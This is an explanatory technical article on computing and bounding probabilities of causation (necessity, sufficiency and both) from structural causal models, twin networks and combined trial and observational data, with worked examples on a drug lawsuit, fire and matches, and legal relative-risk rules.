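# Computing probabilities of causation and applying causal explanation tools to black-box learned models

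## What a probability of causation is and what is needed to state one

A probability of causation is the probability that one event caused another, in the counterfactual sense that depends on what would have happened in the same case had the first event gone the other way. Epidemiologists use such probabilities to attribute disease to an exposure, courts use them to settle liability, and climate scientists use them to attribute heatwaves to emissions. More recently, computer scientists have used them to explain the outputs of learned models. In *Probabilities of causation* (1999), Judea Pearl gave the definitions that most later work uses. He distinguished the probability that a cause was necessary for its effect, the probability that it is sufficient to produce the effect, and the probability that it is both necessary and sufficient.

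In one of his examples, a man takes a drug to relieve a symptom of his disease and dies, and his family sues the manufacturer. The question is whether the drug caused this death.

A correlation between taking the drug and dying does not show that the drug killed the man. Incurable patients may be more inclined to take it because it eases their symptoms, in which case its users would die more often even if it were harmless. A randomised trial removes this problem because chance decides who takes the drug, so the difference in death rates is the drug's average effect. But that average covers everyone in the trial, and the dead man is not a random member of that group, because he chose the drug himself and he died. The average also offsets the deaths the drug causes with the deaths it prevents, so a trial would show a difference of zero both for a drug that does nothing and for one that kills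 one patient in ten and saves another one in ten. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) explains that researchers must normally rely on averages across people because each person's outcome at a given time can be observed under only one treatment.

### Equations, interventions and counterfactuals

Pearl derives the missing outcome from a structural causal model, which consists of one equation per variable and a probability distribution over the background factors that the equations take as inputs. These factors, written U, are whatever the model leaves unexplained, such as a patient's genes or the stage of the disease. Given one setting u of these factors, the equations determine the value of every variable, so all chance in the model comes from uncertainty about u.

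An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. This differs from observing that X equals x. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, give the example of a barometer. Rain is likely when the needle has fallen, but pushing the needle down does not cause rain.

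The counterfactual Y_x is the value Y would have had for this same case if X had been x. To find it, we apply the intervention do(X = x) and solve the altered equations with u unchanged. Keeping u unchanged makes the answer apply to this patient rather than to patients in general.

The consistency rule follows from these definitions. If X was in fact x, then Y_x is the observed Y, because replacing an equation with the value it already produced changes nothing. This rule links counterfactuals to recorded data. For a patient who took the drug, the outcome with the drug is recorded, and only the outcome without it is missing.

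Pearl's example of a bet shows that a probability of causation depends on the equations that determine the outcome. A gambler bets heads or tails on a fair coin and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If he bets heads and wins, the coin must have landed heads, so betting tails would have lost and the bet was needed for the win with probability 1. If the bookie instead ignores the bet and pays out whenever the coin lands heads, the gambler still wins half the time whatever he bets. But when he bets heads and wins, the bet was needed with probability 0, because he would also have won by betting tails. No amount of data on bets and winnings, even from a randomised experiment, can distinguish the two payment rules.

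The statistician Philip Dawid objected to this way of reasoning. Nobody can see one person's outcome both with and without the drug, so a joint probability for the two may seem meaningless. Pearl replies that both outcomes are functions of the same u, computed from two altered copies of one model, so a distribution over u gives them a joint probability. This is a good answer to the objection about meaning, but evidence remains a problem, because the probability in the gambler's case depends on a part of the model that no experiment on bets and winnings can reveal.

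Some mechanisms may stay random even when every background factor is fixed, and Pearl held that a probability of causation then has no unique value. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, obtain a unique value by treating the outcome with the cause and the outcome without it as independent given the background factors. For a bet with no hidden factors and an even chance of winning either way, their rule gives a probability of one half that the bet was needed for a win, which is a third answer from the same win rates. They also prove that random mechanisms allow exactly the same joint distributions over the cause and the two potential outcomes as deterministic ones. Allowing for randomness therefore changes the conclusions drawn from data only when someone adds assumptions about the mechanisms.

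### Four response types and three probabilities

Let X = 1 mean that the cause is present and X = 0 that it is absent, and let Y = 1 mean that the effect occurs and Y = 0 that it does not. The letters x and y stand for X = 1 and Y = 1, and x' and y' for X = 0 and Y = 0. The response type of a case is the list of outcomes it would have under each possible value of the cause, here the pair Y_1 and Y_0. Because the cause and effect are binary, there are only four response types, however complicated the background factors are. A case is called "helped" if the cause would produce the effect and "harmed" if the cause would prevent it, so when the effect is death, a helped case is a patient whom the drug would kill.

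The table applies the types to 100 invented patients, of whom 50 took the drug.

| Response type | Dies with the drug (Y_1) | Dies without it (Y_0) | Among 50 takers | Among 50 non-takers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 30 | 36 |
| Helped | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Harmed | 0 | 1 | 10 | 4 |

The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the effect would have been absent without the cause, given that both occurred:

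PN = P(Y_0 = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

Ten people who took the drug died, four of the always type and six of the helped type. Only those six would have lived without the drug, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 0.6.

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred:

PS = P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

Forty non-takers survived, and the drug would have killed four of them, so PS is 0.1. PS measures the power of a cause only in cases where the cause is absent. Pearl's reason is that producing an effect means bringing it about where it did not already exist, and a drug cannot bring about a death that has already happened.

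The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that a case shows the effect with the cause and not without it:

PNS = P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0)

This is the share of helped cases among all 100 patients, again 0.1.

These patients also show that the usual statistics can differ greatly from PN. The death rate is 20% among both takers and non-takers, so drug and death are uncorrelated. In a large trial on such patients, 20% would die with the drug and 24% without it, because the drug would kill 10% of patients and save 14%. The drug saves lives on balance, but the probability that it killed a taker who died is 60%.

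A single identity connects the three measures, and Pearl proves it from the consistency rule. Split the helped cases by what they actually did. A helped case with the cause present must have shown the effect, so these are the cases with X = 1 and Y = 1 in which the effect would have been absent without the cause. Their probability is P(x, y) times PN. A helped case with the cause absent cannot have shown the effect, and by the same reasoning these cases have probability P(x', y') times PS. No case is in both groups, so the two probabilities add:

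PNS = P(x, y) PN + P(x', y') PS

For the patients above, this is 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.10, as expected. The identity holds without any assumption about confounding, but computing one measure from another requires more information.

In much of the literature, such information comes from two assumptions, exogeneity and monotonicity. Exogeneity means that cause and effect are not confounded, so the mix of response types is the same with and without the cause, as in a randomised trial. Monotonicity means that the cause never prevents the effect, so no case is of the harmed type. Neither assumption holds for the invented patients.

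### Which measure fits which task

PN is the relevant probability when assigning blame after an event. Hannart and colleagues imagine someone who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted public place and hits a bystander a kilometre away. PS is close to zero, since the lightest gust would have made the bullet miss, but PN is close to one, and a court will convict. In a civil case, the plaintiff needs a PN above one half. Group studies do not directly provide this probability. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, in *Differential Etiology*, explain that a plaintiff in a toxic-substance case must prove both that the exposure can cause the injury at all and that it caused this plaintiff's injury. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, tell American judges that epidemiology addresses the first question.

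PS measures the risk or potential benefit of a new action. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the example of Mr. B, who has survived the disease without the drug and is considering whether to start taking it. He needs the probability that the drug would kill someone who has survived without it. Neither the death rate among users nor the death rate in the trial is the right figure for him, because his survival without the drug is evidence about his response type.

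PS also explains why people cite a struck match, rather than oxygen, as the cause of a fire. The fire needs both, so both have a high PN. Pearl points out that the PS of the match is the probability that oxygen is present, which is nearly one, while the PS of the oxygen is the probability that somebody strikes a match, which is much lower.

The rule that PN applies to past events and PS to future ones is only approximate. A planner who asks what would be gained by removing an existing cause is asking about necessity, so Hannart and colleagues use PN for the benefits of cutting emissions and PS for the costs of not cutting them.

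PNS measures how often the cause decides the outcome across a whole population, without conditioning on who was exposed or who fell ill. A health service might use it to estimate the share of patients who would recover with a treatment but not without it.

All three measures depend on how one defines the effect. Hannart and colleagues reanalysed the European heatwave of 2003 using climate simulations with and without human influence. From wide ranges of estimates they picked a chance of 1 in 125 per year for such a summer with that influence and 1 in 1,250 without it. Assuming exogeneity and monotonicity, they obtained a PN of 0.9 and a PS of 0.0072: emissions were very probably needed for the heatwave of that year but came nowhere near guaranteeing it. When they redefined the effect as at least one such summer in 200 years, both measures came to about 0.8. (That calculation holds the yearly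 chances constant, which they concede is unrealistic.)

The cut-off date used to define the effect can matter just as much. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* describes an exposed man who dies early in a study and an unexposed twin who dies later, but before the study ends. If the effect is "dead by the end of the study", the man is of the always type and the exposure was not needed for his death, although it shortened his life by years. If the cut-off date falls between the two deaths, he is a helped case.

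### Attributable fractions before 1999

Practitioners were computing a quantity they called a probability of causation well before Pearl's definitions. According to *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018), the US National Institutes of Health first estimated one for radiation-related cancers in 1985, and South Korea has calculated it in compensation cases since 2005. Epidemiologists usually worked from the relative risk (RR), the disease rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. The quantity 1 − 1/RR was called the attributable fraction, and it exceeds one half when the relative risk exceeds 2. This led to a rule of thumb in American litigation. The 1994 edition of the federal courts' manual, as quoted on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, put the threshold for "more likely than not"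 at a relative risk above 2.

Tian and Pearl consider the name a misnomer. The fraction is a ratio of observed rates, and it equals PN only under exogeneity and monotonicity, assumptions its users rarely stated. Under exogeneity alone, it is a lower bound on PN. In that case, a relative risk above 2 proves the plaintiff's case, but a smaller one does not refute it. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, stresses this point.

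### Three states of knowledge

How to obtain a probability of causation depends on what one knows about the system. When one knows the equations and the distribution of the background factors, as with the rules of a bet or the wiring of a circuit, one can calculate PN, PS and PNS exactly.

In medicine and law, the analyst more often has only data and perhaps a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) notes that the definitions do not depend on a fully specified diagram, so they still apply. A quantity is identified if the available data and assumptions fix it to one value. Probabilities of causation are usually not identified in this setting, but the analyst can still compute sharp bounds, the narrowest interval that the data and assumptions allow. The lawsuit over the drug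 is one such case, and with both trial data and records of patients' own choices, the interval can be surprisingly narrow.

The situation is different for a computer system that anyone can run again. Such a system may be a black box, a model whose output can be observed for chosen inputs but whose inner workings are unknown or unused. In *From Plausible to Causal*, Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026) discuss online communities simulated with language models, where a researcher can run the same thread with and without a moderation measure. In their invented example, 30% of threads escalate to severe harassment without a bot that answers the first uncivil message, and 8% escalate with it. Taking the bot's absence as the cause, and assuming monotonicity, they compute a probability of necessity (PN) of 0.73 and a probability of sufficiency (PS) of 0.24. This means the bot would probably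 have prevented a given escalation that happened without it, but most threads that stayed civil with the bot would also have stayed civil without it. They add that such figures hold for the simulator, and for a real community only so far as the simulator resembles it.

Running a deterministic system on the same case with and without the change reveals both outcomes and therefore the response type, which a doctor can't observe in a patient. If the output is partly random, the two runs may differ for reasons unrelated to the change, so the investigator needs an assumption about how the randomness in one run relates to that in the other. Queries also don't show how changing one input would affect the others in the real world. A lending model returns a decision for any income typed into it, but no number of these decisions will show whether an applicant with that income would also have had a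 longer employment record or less debt.

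## Computing the exact value from a fully known structural causal model

The usual procedure for calculating PN, PS and PNS from a known model has three steps, which Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Update the distribution of the background factors on what happened. Settings that conflict with the evidence drop out, and the others keep their relative probabilities.
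2. Replace the equation of the cause with its counterfactual value.
3. Solve the altered equations for each remaining setting, and add up the probabilities of the settings that give the outcome in question.

### The match and the oxygen

Take a room in which a fire needs oxygen and something to ignite it, either a match or some other spark:

fire = oxygen AND (match OR other spark)

Oxygen is present with probability 0.95, someone strikes a match with probability 0.1, and another spark occurs with probability 0.02, all independently. Each background factor determines whether one of these three is present, so there are eight possible settings. The last two columns of the table give the result of solving the equation again with the match forced to be absent or present.

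| Oxygen | Match | Other spark | Probability | Fire | Fire without a match | Fire with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.0019 | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.0931 | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 0.0171 | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.8379 | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | 0.0001 | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | 0.0049 | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | 0.0009 | no | no | no |
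| no | no | no | 0.0441 | no | no | no |

Suppose someone struck a match and a fire broke out. Only two settings fit this evidence, both with oxygen, and their probabilities add up to 0.095. Dividing each by that total gives a probability of 0.02 that there was also another spark and 0.98 that there was not. With the match removed, the equation becomes fire = oxygen AND other spark, so the fire disappears exactly when there was no other spark. The match therefore has a PN of 0.98.

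For PS, suppose instead that there was neither a match nor a fire. Three settings fit, with a total probability of 0.8829. Adding the match reduces the equation to fire = oxygen. Only one of the three settings has oxygen, and its probability is 0.8379, so PS is 0.8379 / 0.8829, or about 0.949.

PNS has no evidence to update on. It is the total probability of the settings in which fire occurs with a match and not without one, which is 0.0931 + 0.8379 = 0.931. The identity that connects the three measures gives the same number:

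P(match, fire) × PN + P(no match, no fire) × PS = 0.095 × 0.98 + 0.8829 × 0.949 = 0.931

Oxygen has a PN of 1, since no fire starts without it. In a room without oxygen, the absence of a fire is no evidence about matches or sparks, so the PS of oxygen is the probability that something would have ignited the fire, 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.118. The match and the oxygen have nearly the same PN but very different PS, which is why people blame the match.

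Skipping the update would have changed the result only slightly here. If an experimenter kept matches out of the room, the probability of no fire would be 0.981, just above the PN of 0.98. The first figure is higher because it includes cases where the room has no oxygen, which the actual fire rules out.

Pearl works through a simpler version with no other spark. He computes the counterfactuals from a rule about how fire works and two ordinary probabilities. He notes that this requires no prior assumptions about counterfactuals and no imagined experiment on oxygen, which is hard to manipulate in practice. Knowledge of the mechanism replaces the trial that would be needed in other cases, so the answer is only as good as that knowledge.

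His example of why the update matters contains a slip. Two independent fair coins decide whether there is oxygen and whether someone strikes a match, and he obtains a PS of 1/3 for the match, below the 1/2 that an experiment would show. But he updates only on the absence of fire, while his definition of PS also conditions on the absence of the match. Once we know that nobody struck a match, the lack of fire is no evidence about oxygen, so PS is also 1/2. His other variant, in which a single coin decides both, does show why the update matters. An experimenter who strikes matches still gets a fire half the time, but when there is neither match nor fire, the oxygen is missing too, so PS is 0.

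### Twin networks and sampling

The updated distribution can be awkward to store. Oxygen and the other spark start out independent, but they become dependent once we learn that there was neither a match nor a fire, because if there was a spark, the oxygen must have been missing. In a large model, the evidence can make many background factors dependent in this way, and the first step then requires a joint table over all of them.

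In 1994 Alexander Balke and Pearl proposed a way around this, the twin network. It contains one set of background factors and two copies of everything else, one for the actual world and one for the counterfactual world. For the fire, with an asterisk marking the counterfactual copy, the equations are:

fire = oxygen AND (match OR other spark)

fire\* = oxygen AND (match\* OR other spark), with match\* = 0

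Oxygen and the other spark depend only on background factors, so they have the same values in both worlds and don't need separate symbols. PN is now an ordinary conditional probability in one larger model, the probability that fire\* is absent given that match and fire are present. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (Habib, Belle and He, 2026) writes such queries as a ratio of two probabilities, which here is 0.0931 / 0.095 = 0.98. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) confirms on a worked example that the twin model and the three steps agree. Software can build the network automatically, as bnlearn's *Interventions and counterfactuals* shows for R.

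The actual and counterfactual worlds must share their background factors. If the factors were drawn separately for each world, the actual fire would be no evidence about the counterfactual room, and PN would be 0.981. That error is tiny, but in the example of the gambler who wins by guessing a coin toss, the same mistake changes PN from 1 to 1/2. The pseudocode in Habib and colleagues makes this mistake, although their equations and text correctly share the factors between worlds.

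Sampling gives an approximate answer when a model is too large for exact calculation or exists only as a simulation program. The sampler draws a setting of the background factors, runs the equations, and keeps the draw if the cause and the effect both occurred. It then reruns the equations on each kept draw with the cause switched off. The share of kept draws in which the effect disappears estimates PN. Of 100,000 draws from the fire model, about 9,500 would contain both match and fire, and about 9,310 of those would lose the fire without the match. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.0014. The method is wasteful because it discards every draw that doesn't fit the evidence. If the evidence has a probability of one in a million, a million draws yield one usable case on average.

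### What the second world costs

Eight settings are easy to list, but thirty yes-or-no factors have more than a billion settings. Standard algorithms avoid listing them all by summing out one variable at a time. To remove a variable, the algorithm needs a table over that variable and all its current neighbours, and the removal links those neighbours to one another. The treewidth of a network is one less than the number of variables in the largest such table, when variables are removed in the order that keeps that table smallest. A chain of variables has treewidth 1, while densely connected networks have a high treewidth. For n variables and treewidth w, the run time grows at most in proportion to n × exp(w).

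Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022), in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*, proved that if a network has treewidth w, its twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1. They start from a removal order for the original network and remove each variable's copy directly after the variable. Each table then covers at most the variables of the original table and their copies, so a maximum of w + 1 variables becomes a maximum of 2w + 2.

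The run time of a counterfactual query is at most roughly the square of that of an ordinary query. With yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 10, the largest table has 2,048 entries in the original network and at most about 4.2 million in the twin network. So if ordinary queries remain tractable as a family of models grows, counterfactual queries do too. But squaring the run time can still make queries on a particular model impractical. At treewidth 20, the largest table could go from 2 million entries to 4 trillion.

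Some networks reach the bound. But on random networks of 50 to 300 variables, Han and colleagues found that the twin's width was always less than double the original's, and often much less. They computed these widths with fast heuristics, because finding the best removal order is a hard problem. They also extended the bound to questions that compare N worlds, where the treewidth is at most N(w + 1) − 1.

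### Why the equations are needed

All of this takes the equations as given, and the gambler's two payment rules already showed that data on the variables themselves cannot replace them. The same contrast can be written as two equations. Let U be a fair coin that nobody observes, let X be independent of it, and compare:

- Y = U
- Y = X XOR U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1

In both models, Y is 1 half the time for either value of X, whether X arose naturally or an experimenter set it. The models therefore agree on all observational and experimental data about X and Y, but they give different values of PN for a case with X = 1 and Y = 1. Under Y = U, the coin must have been 1, so Y would still have been 1 had X been 0, and PN is 0. Under the XOR equation, the coin must have been 0, so Y would have been 0 had X been 0, and PN is 1.

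The two models produce the same data from different response types. The first contains always and never types in equal shares, and the second contains helped and harmed cases in equal shares. Mixing the models also leaves the data unchanged. If the XOR equation governs 30% of cases and Y = U governs the rest, PN is 0.3, and changing that percentage can give PN any value between 0 and 1.

The ambiguity grows with the size of the system. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) builds models from m such pairs of variables, where each pair may follow either equation. Knowing the exact result of every possible experiment that fixes variables to chosen values would still leave 2^m different sets of counterfactual answers, or 1,024 for ten pairs.

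### A point value from conditional probabilities

Many models do not include equations. A causal Bayesian network, for example, consists of a causal diagram and a table for each variable that gives the probability of its values under every setting of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing into it. We can use the network to predict the effect of any intervention, but computing PN requires a further assumption because both coin models produce the same network when U is left out.

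Running the three steps directly on the tables can give the wrong answer. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Galhotra and Halpern, 2024) shows this with a small counterexample, following earlier work by Sander Beckers. In it, a table makes a variable a fair coin flip, and the coin came up heads. If nobody changes anything, the probability of heads in that same case must be 1. The three steps return 1/2 because the coin's randomness is in the table, where the update on background factors does not affect it, so the prediction step flips the coin again.

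Galhotra and Halpern instead assume, much as Watson and Beckers do for random mechanisms, that the outcomes a variable would have under different settings of its parents are independent of one another. Knowing that this case shows the effect with the cause then reveals nothing more about what it would show without the cause, once the other parents are fixed. If X is a parent of Y and C stands for Y's other parents, it follows that

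PN = Σ_c P(C = c | X = 1, Y = 1) × P(Y = 0 | X = 0, C = c)

The first factor is the probability of the other parents' values given what happened, and the second is an entry in Y's conditional probability table. One can estimate both from observed frequencies without an experiment. PS has a matching formula, and PNS follows from the identity.

In the coin example, Y has no parent other than X once U is left out, so the formula reduces to P(Y = 0 | X = 0) = 1/2. The assumption in effect makes all four response types equally common. The result is wrong for both models, whose true values are 0 and 1, because the network omits U, which affects Y under both values of X. If U is observed and included in the network as a parent of Y, the same formula gives 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

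A factor can sometimes be omitted without making the result wrong. If we drop the other spark from the fire model and keep the oxygen, the formula still gives the match a PN of 0.98 and a PS of 0.949. With oxygen and a match, the fire is certain whether or not the other spark occurs, so it is trivially independent of everything else.

Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, defends this approach and proves that it gives the same PN, PS and PNS as two of his own. Pearl's approach relies on background factors that make every equation deterministic, and Beckers argues that for some choices of variables no such factors exist. If a model contains every real cause, he says, a dependence between the actual and counterfactual outcomes would be an artefact of the notation. That seems a reasonable rule for a complete model, but it doesn't justify treating an incomplete model as complete,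 which gave the wrong answer when the model left out the real coin U.

The assumption is therefore credible when the model includes everything that influences the effect, even factors that influence nothing else. As examples, Galhotra and Halpern suggest software debugging, where engineers can see the code's parameters and environment, and factories with sensors at every stage. Beckers points to systems that people have built, including language models that sample their words. The assumption can also hold by construction, as in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), whose test problems give each variable an independent noise term for each setting of its parents.

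The independence assumption is much harder to defend in medicine. For instance, frailty raises a patient's risk of death with or without a drug. Patients who died after taking the drug are therefore frailer than average and more likely to have died without it, so a calculation that omits frailty and assumes independence will overstate the probability that the drug was needed for the death.

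## Bounding the value from data when the equations are unknown

In a lawsuit over a drug, the equations that determine who lives and who dies are unknown. There may still be data from a randomised trial and from patients who chose for themselves, which together rule out many mixes of response types. For a binary cause and a binary effect, Tian and Pearl's method finds the smallest and largest probability of causation among the mixes that fit the data. The true value must lie between these bounds.

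### Eight unknowns and a linear programme

A patient has one of four response types and, when free to choose, either takes the drug or doesn't. That makes the eight groups in the earlier table of 100 invented patients. The group sizes determine PN, PS and PNS, so Tian and Pearl treat the sizes as the unknowns and don't need the equations.

Studies show only the combined sizes of groups, not the size of any single group. In the table below, a taker is someone who takes the drug when free to choose, even if a trial would have kept them off it.

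| Observable rate | Groups it adds up |
|---|---|
| Took the drug and died, P(x, y) | always takers + helped takers |
| Took the drug and survived, P(x, y') | never takers + harmed takers |
| Went without and died, P(x', y) | always non-takers + harmed non-takers |
| Went without and survived, P(x', y') | never non-takers + helped non-takers |
| Trial death rate with the drug, P(Y_1 = 1) | everyone of the always and helped types |
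| Trial death rate without it, P(Y_0 = 1) | everyone of the always and harmed types |

The trial rates mix takers and non-takers because each arm is a random sample of the whole population.

Every row is a linear equation, and no group can have a negative size. Finding the extremes of PN under these constraints is a linear programme, the standard problem of making a weighted sum as small or as large as possible. Six equations for eight unknowns leave a two-dimensional region of possible answers, with the extremes at its corners. Balke had written a program that solves such problems symbolically, so it returns formulas that work for any data. The bounds are sharp because the search covers every mix that fits. (For causes and effects with more than two values, Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved that closed-form bounds are sharp too.)

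### Deriving the bounds on PN by hand

When everyone chooses for themselves, the people who die are those of the always type, the helped takers and the harmed non-takers. When nobody gets the drug, the people who die are those of the always type and everyone of the harmed type. Subtracting the second death rate from the first cancels most of the groups:

P(y) − P(Y_0 = 1) = helped takers − harmed takers

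PN is the number of helped takers divided by the number of takers who died, P(x, y). Since there cannot be fewer than zero harmed takers, the helped takers make up at least P(y) − P(Y_0 = 1). And since the harmed takers all survived, they make up at most P(x, y'), which limits the helped takers to P(y) − P(Y_0 = 1) + P(x, y'). That sum simplifies to P(Y_0 = 0) − P(x', y'), so

max(0, [P(y) − P(Y_0 = 1)] / P(x, y)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, [P(Y_0 = 0) − P(x', y')] / P(x, y))

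For PS, the same subtraction with the other trial arm shows that P(Y_1 = 1) − P(y) equals the helped non-takers minus the harmed non-takers. It follows that

max(0, [P(Y_1 = 1) − P(y)] / P(x', y')) ≤ PS ≤ min(1, [P(Y_1 = 1) − P(x, y)] / P(x', y'))

PNS counts helped people in both groups, and it has four candidates for each end. The lower bound is the largest of

0, P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1), P(y) − P(Y_0 = 1), P(Y_1 = 1) − P(y)

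and the upper bound is the smallest of

P(Y_1 = 1), P(Y_0 = 0), P(x, y) + P(x', y'), P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1) + P(x, y') + P(x', y)

### The drug lawsuit

Tian and Pearl give the court in their example these invented figures:

| | Trial, given the drug | Trial, kept off it | Chose the drug | Chose to go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survived | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

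The manufacturer relies on the trial, where the drug raised the death rate only from 1.4% to 1.6%. The trial's excess risk ratio (another name for the attributable fraction, 1 − 1/RR) is 0.125. By that figure, the drug probably did not kill the man. The records seem even more favourable to the manufacturer, because people who chose the drug died at one-fourteenth the rate of those who did not.

Combining the two sources reverses the conclusion. Half of the patients in the records took the drug, so P(y) = 0.015 and P(x, y) = 0.001. The lower bound on PN is then (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1, which means that every patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

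Half of all patients avoid the drug, and 28 in 1,000 of that half die, so people who avoid the drug and die make up 14 in 1,000 of the whole population. The trial's control group is a random sample of that population, kept off the drug, and 14 in 1,000 of them die. The people who would have avoided the drug anyway account for all of those deaths, so everyone who would have chosen the drug would survive without it.

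The manufacturer also asks the court to ignore the records, arguing that dying patients may be more inclined to take the drug. Comparing the records with the drug trial shows that they are biased, but in the opposite direction, because the dying patients in this example avoid the drug.

The same counting bounds PS. Per 1,000 people, 16 die in the trial's drug arm, one taker and 15 non-takers, while 14 non-takers die without the drug. The drug could therefore kill as few as one non-taker who would otherwise survive, if it saves none, or as many as 15, if it saves all 14 who would otherwise die. Dividing these counts by the 486 in 1,000 who avoid the drug and survive puts PS between 0.002 and 0.031. Adding the one taker to each count and dividing by 1,000 puts PNS between 0.002 and 0.016.

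This PS is the risk Mr. B would take by starting the drug. He had guessed 0.2% from the death rate among users, but his risk could be as high as 3.1%, nearly twice the trial's figure. The calculation assumes that his susceptibility has not changed since he survived. Tian and Pearl find this reasonable for patients but less so for economies, where outside shocks come quickly. A trial on surviving non-users, they add, would measure the risk directly.

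They also admit that they contrived the numbers, and the certainty about PN is fragile. With 15 deaths in the control group instead of 14, the lower bound on PN falls from 1 to 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 1 and excludes nothing. If 52% of patients chose the drug rather than 50%, with the same death rates, the lower bound would be 0.46. A real court would have to allow for sampling error before treating PN as settled.

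Even perfect data from both trials and records may not give a useful answer. Among the 100 invented patients, PN is 0.6, but their trial rates and records are compatible with any value from 0 to 1.

In other cases the second source narrows the bounds considerably but doesn't give an exact value. Li and Pearl (2022) imagine a vaccine trial in which 53% of vaccinated people and 48% of unvaccinated people escape infection. The trial alone puts PNS, here the share of people whom the vaccine protects, between 0.05 and 0.52. Adding records of 1,500 people who chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated narrows this to between 0.33 and 0.41, and Li and Pearl conclude that the vaccine is effective. They don't mention that the same figures prove serious harm. The vaccine raises the share who escape infection by only five percentage points, so if it protects at least 33% of people, it must also infect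 at least 28% of people who would otherwise have escaped.

### What exogeneity and monotonicity add

Under exogeneity, people who chose the drug die at the same rate as people whom a trial assigned to it, and likewise for those without it. Either source of data can then stand in for the other. With RR = P(y | x) / P(y | x'), the bounds on PN become

max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, P(y' | x') / P(y | x))

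PNS lies between max(0, P(y | x) − P(y | x')) and min(P(y | x), P(y' | x')), and dividing both limits by P(y' | x') gives the bounds on PS.

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, explain the interval using a trial in which 30% of people recover from a headache with aspirin and 12% recover without it. Ann took aspirin and recovered. Of 100 people like her, 30 would recover with aspirin and 12 without it. If those 12 are all among the 30, the other 18 needed the aspirin, and PN is 18/30 = 0.6. If none of them are, all 30 needed it, and PN is 1. Both cases, and any in between, fit the trial data, so PN could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.

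Whether exogeneity holds can depend on what the person judging it already knows. Ann knows how bad her headache is, so she learns nothing new from her decision to take an aspirin. An onlooker might infer from her decision that the headache was severe, and then Ann no longer resembles a random member of the trial.

The bounds require only that the rates match, which one can test by comparing a trial with records. A stronger condition, that takers and non-takers have the same mix of response types, can't be tested. Assuming it doesn't narrow the intervals, but it relates the measures to one another, so that PN = PNS / P(y | x).

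Monotonicity removes the harmed groups, which were the only unknown part of the subtraction. With both kinds of data, all three measures become points:

PN = [P(y) − P(Y_0 = 1)] / P(x, y)

PS = [P(Y_1 = 1) − P(y)] / P(x', y')

PNS = P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1)

In the lawsuit, PN stays at 1, while PS and PNS both drop to 0.002. If the drug never saves anyone, Mr. B's guess was right.

If exogeneity also holds, these reduce to familiar statistics. PN becomes the excess risk ratio, PNS becomes the difference between the two risks, and PS becomes that difference divided by P(y' | x'). The psychologist Patricia Cheng had proposed this formula for PS, under the name "causal power", to explain how people judge the strength of causes.

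When monotonicity holds but exogeneity fails, the excess risk ratio needs a correction for confounding:

PN = (1 − 1/RR) + [P(y | x') − P(Y_0 = 1)] / P(x, y)

In the lawsuit's records RR is 1/14, so the first term is −13. Adding the correction of 14 gives 1. An uncorrected ratio can be this misleading when the effect is rare, because the correction divides a small bias by a very small number.

The table shows what each combination gives for PN.

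| Assumptions | Trial only | Records only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogeneity and monotonicity | point | point | point |
| Exogeneity only | bounds | bounds | bounds |
| Monotonicity only | vacuous | vacuous | point |
| Neither | vacuous | vacuous | bounds |

Data from a trial alone are enough to bound the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) without any assumption, and to determine it exactly under monotonicity. Observational records alone give only an upper bound, P(x, y) + P(x', y').

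### The "relative risk above 2" rule

In *Cook v. United States*, a 1982 case quoted by Schachtman Law, the court applied this rule to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, in people who had received the swine flu vaccine. Evidence that vaccination more than doubled the risk was enough for the plaintiff. In 2004, a federal court in California went further and required a doubling of the risk as proof that silicone breast implants had caused a plaintiff's disease, according to *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025).

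Without confounding, the reasoning in *Cook* is sound and conservative, because 1 − 1/RR is then only the lower bound on PN. For a rare disease with a relative risk of 1.5, PN could be anywhere from one third to 1. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg note in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) that the upper bound is below 1 only if the risks with and without the exposure add up to more than 1. A doubled risk is therefore sufficient but not necessary for PN to exceed one half, and requiring it disadvantages the plaintiff.

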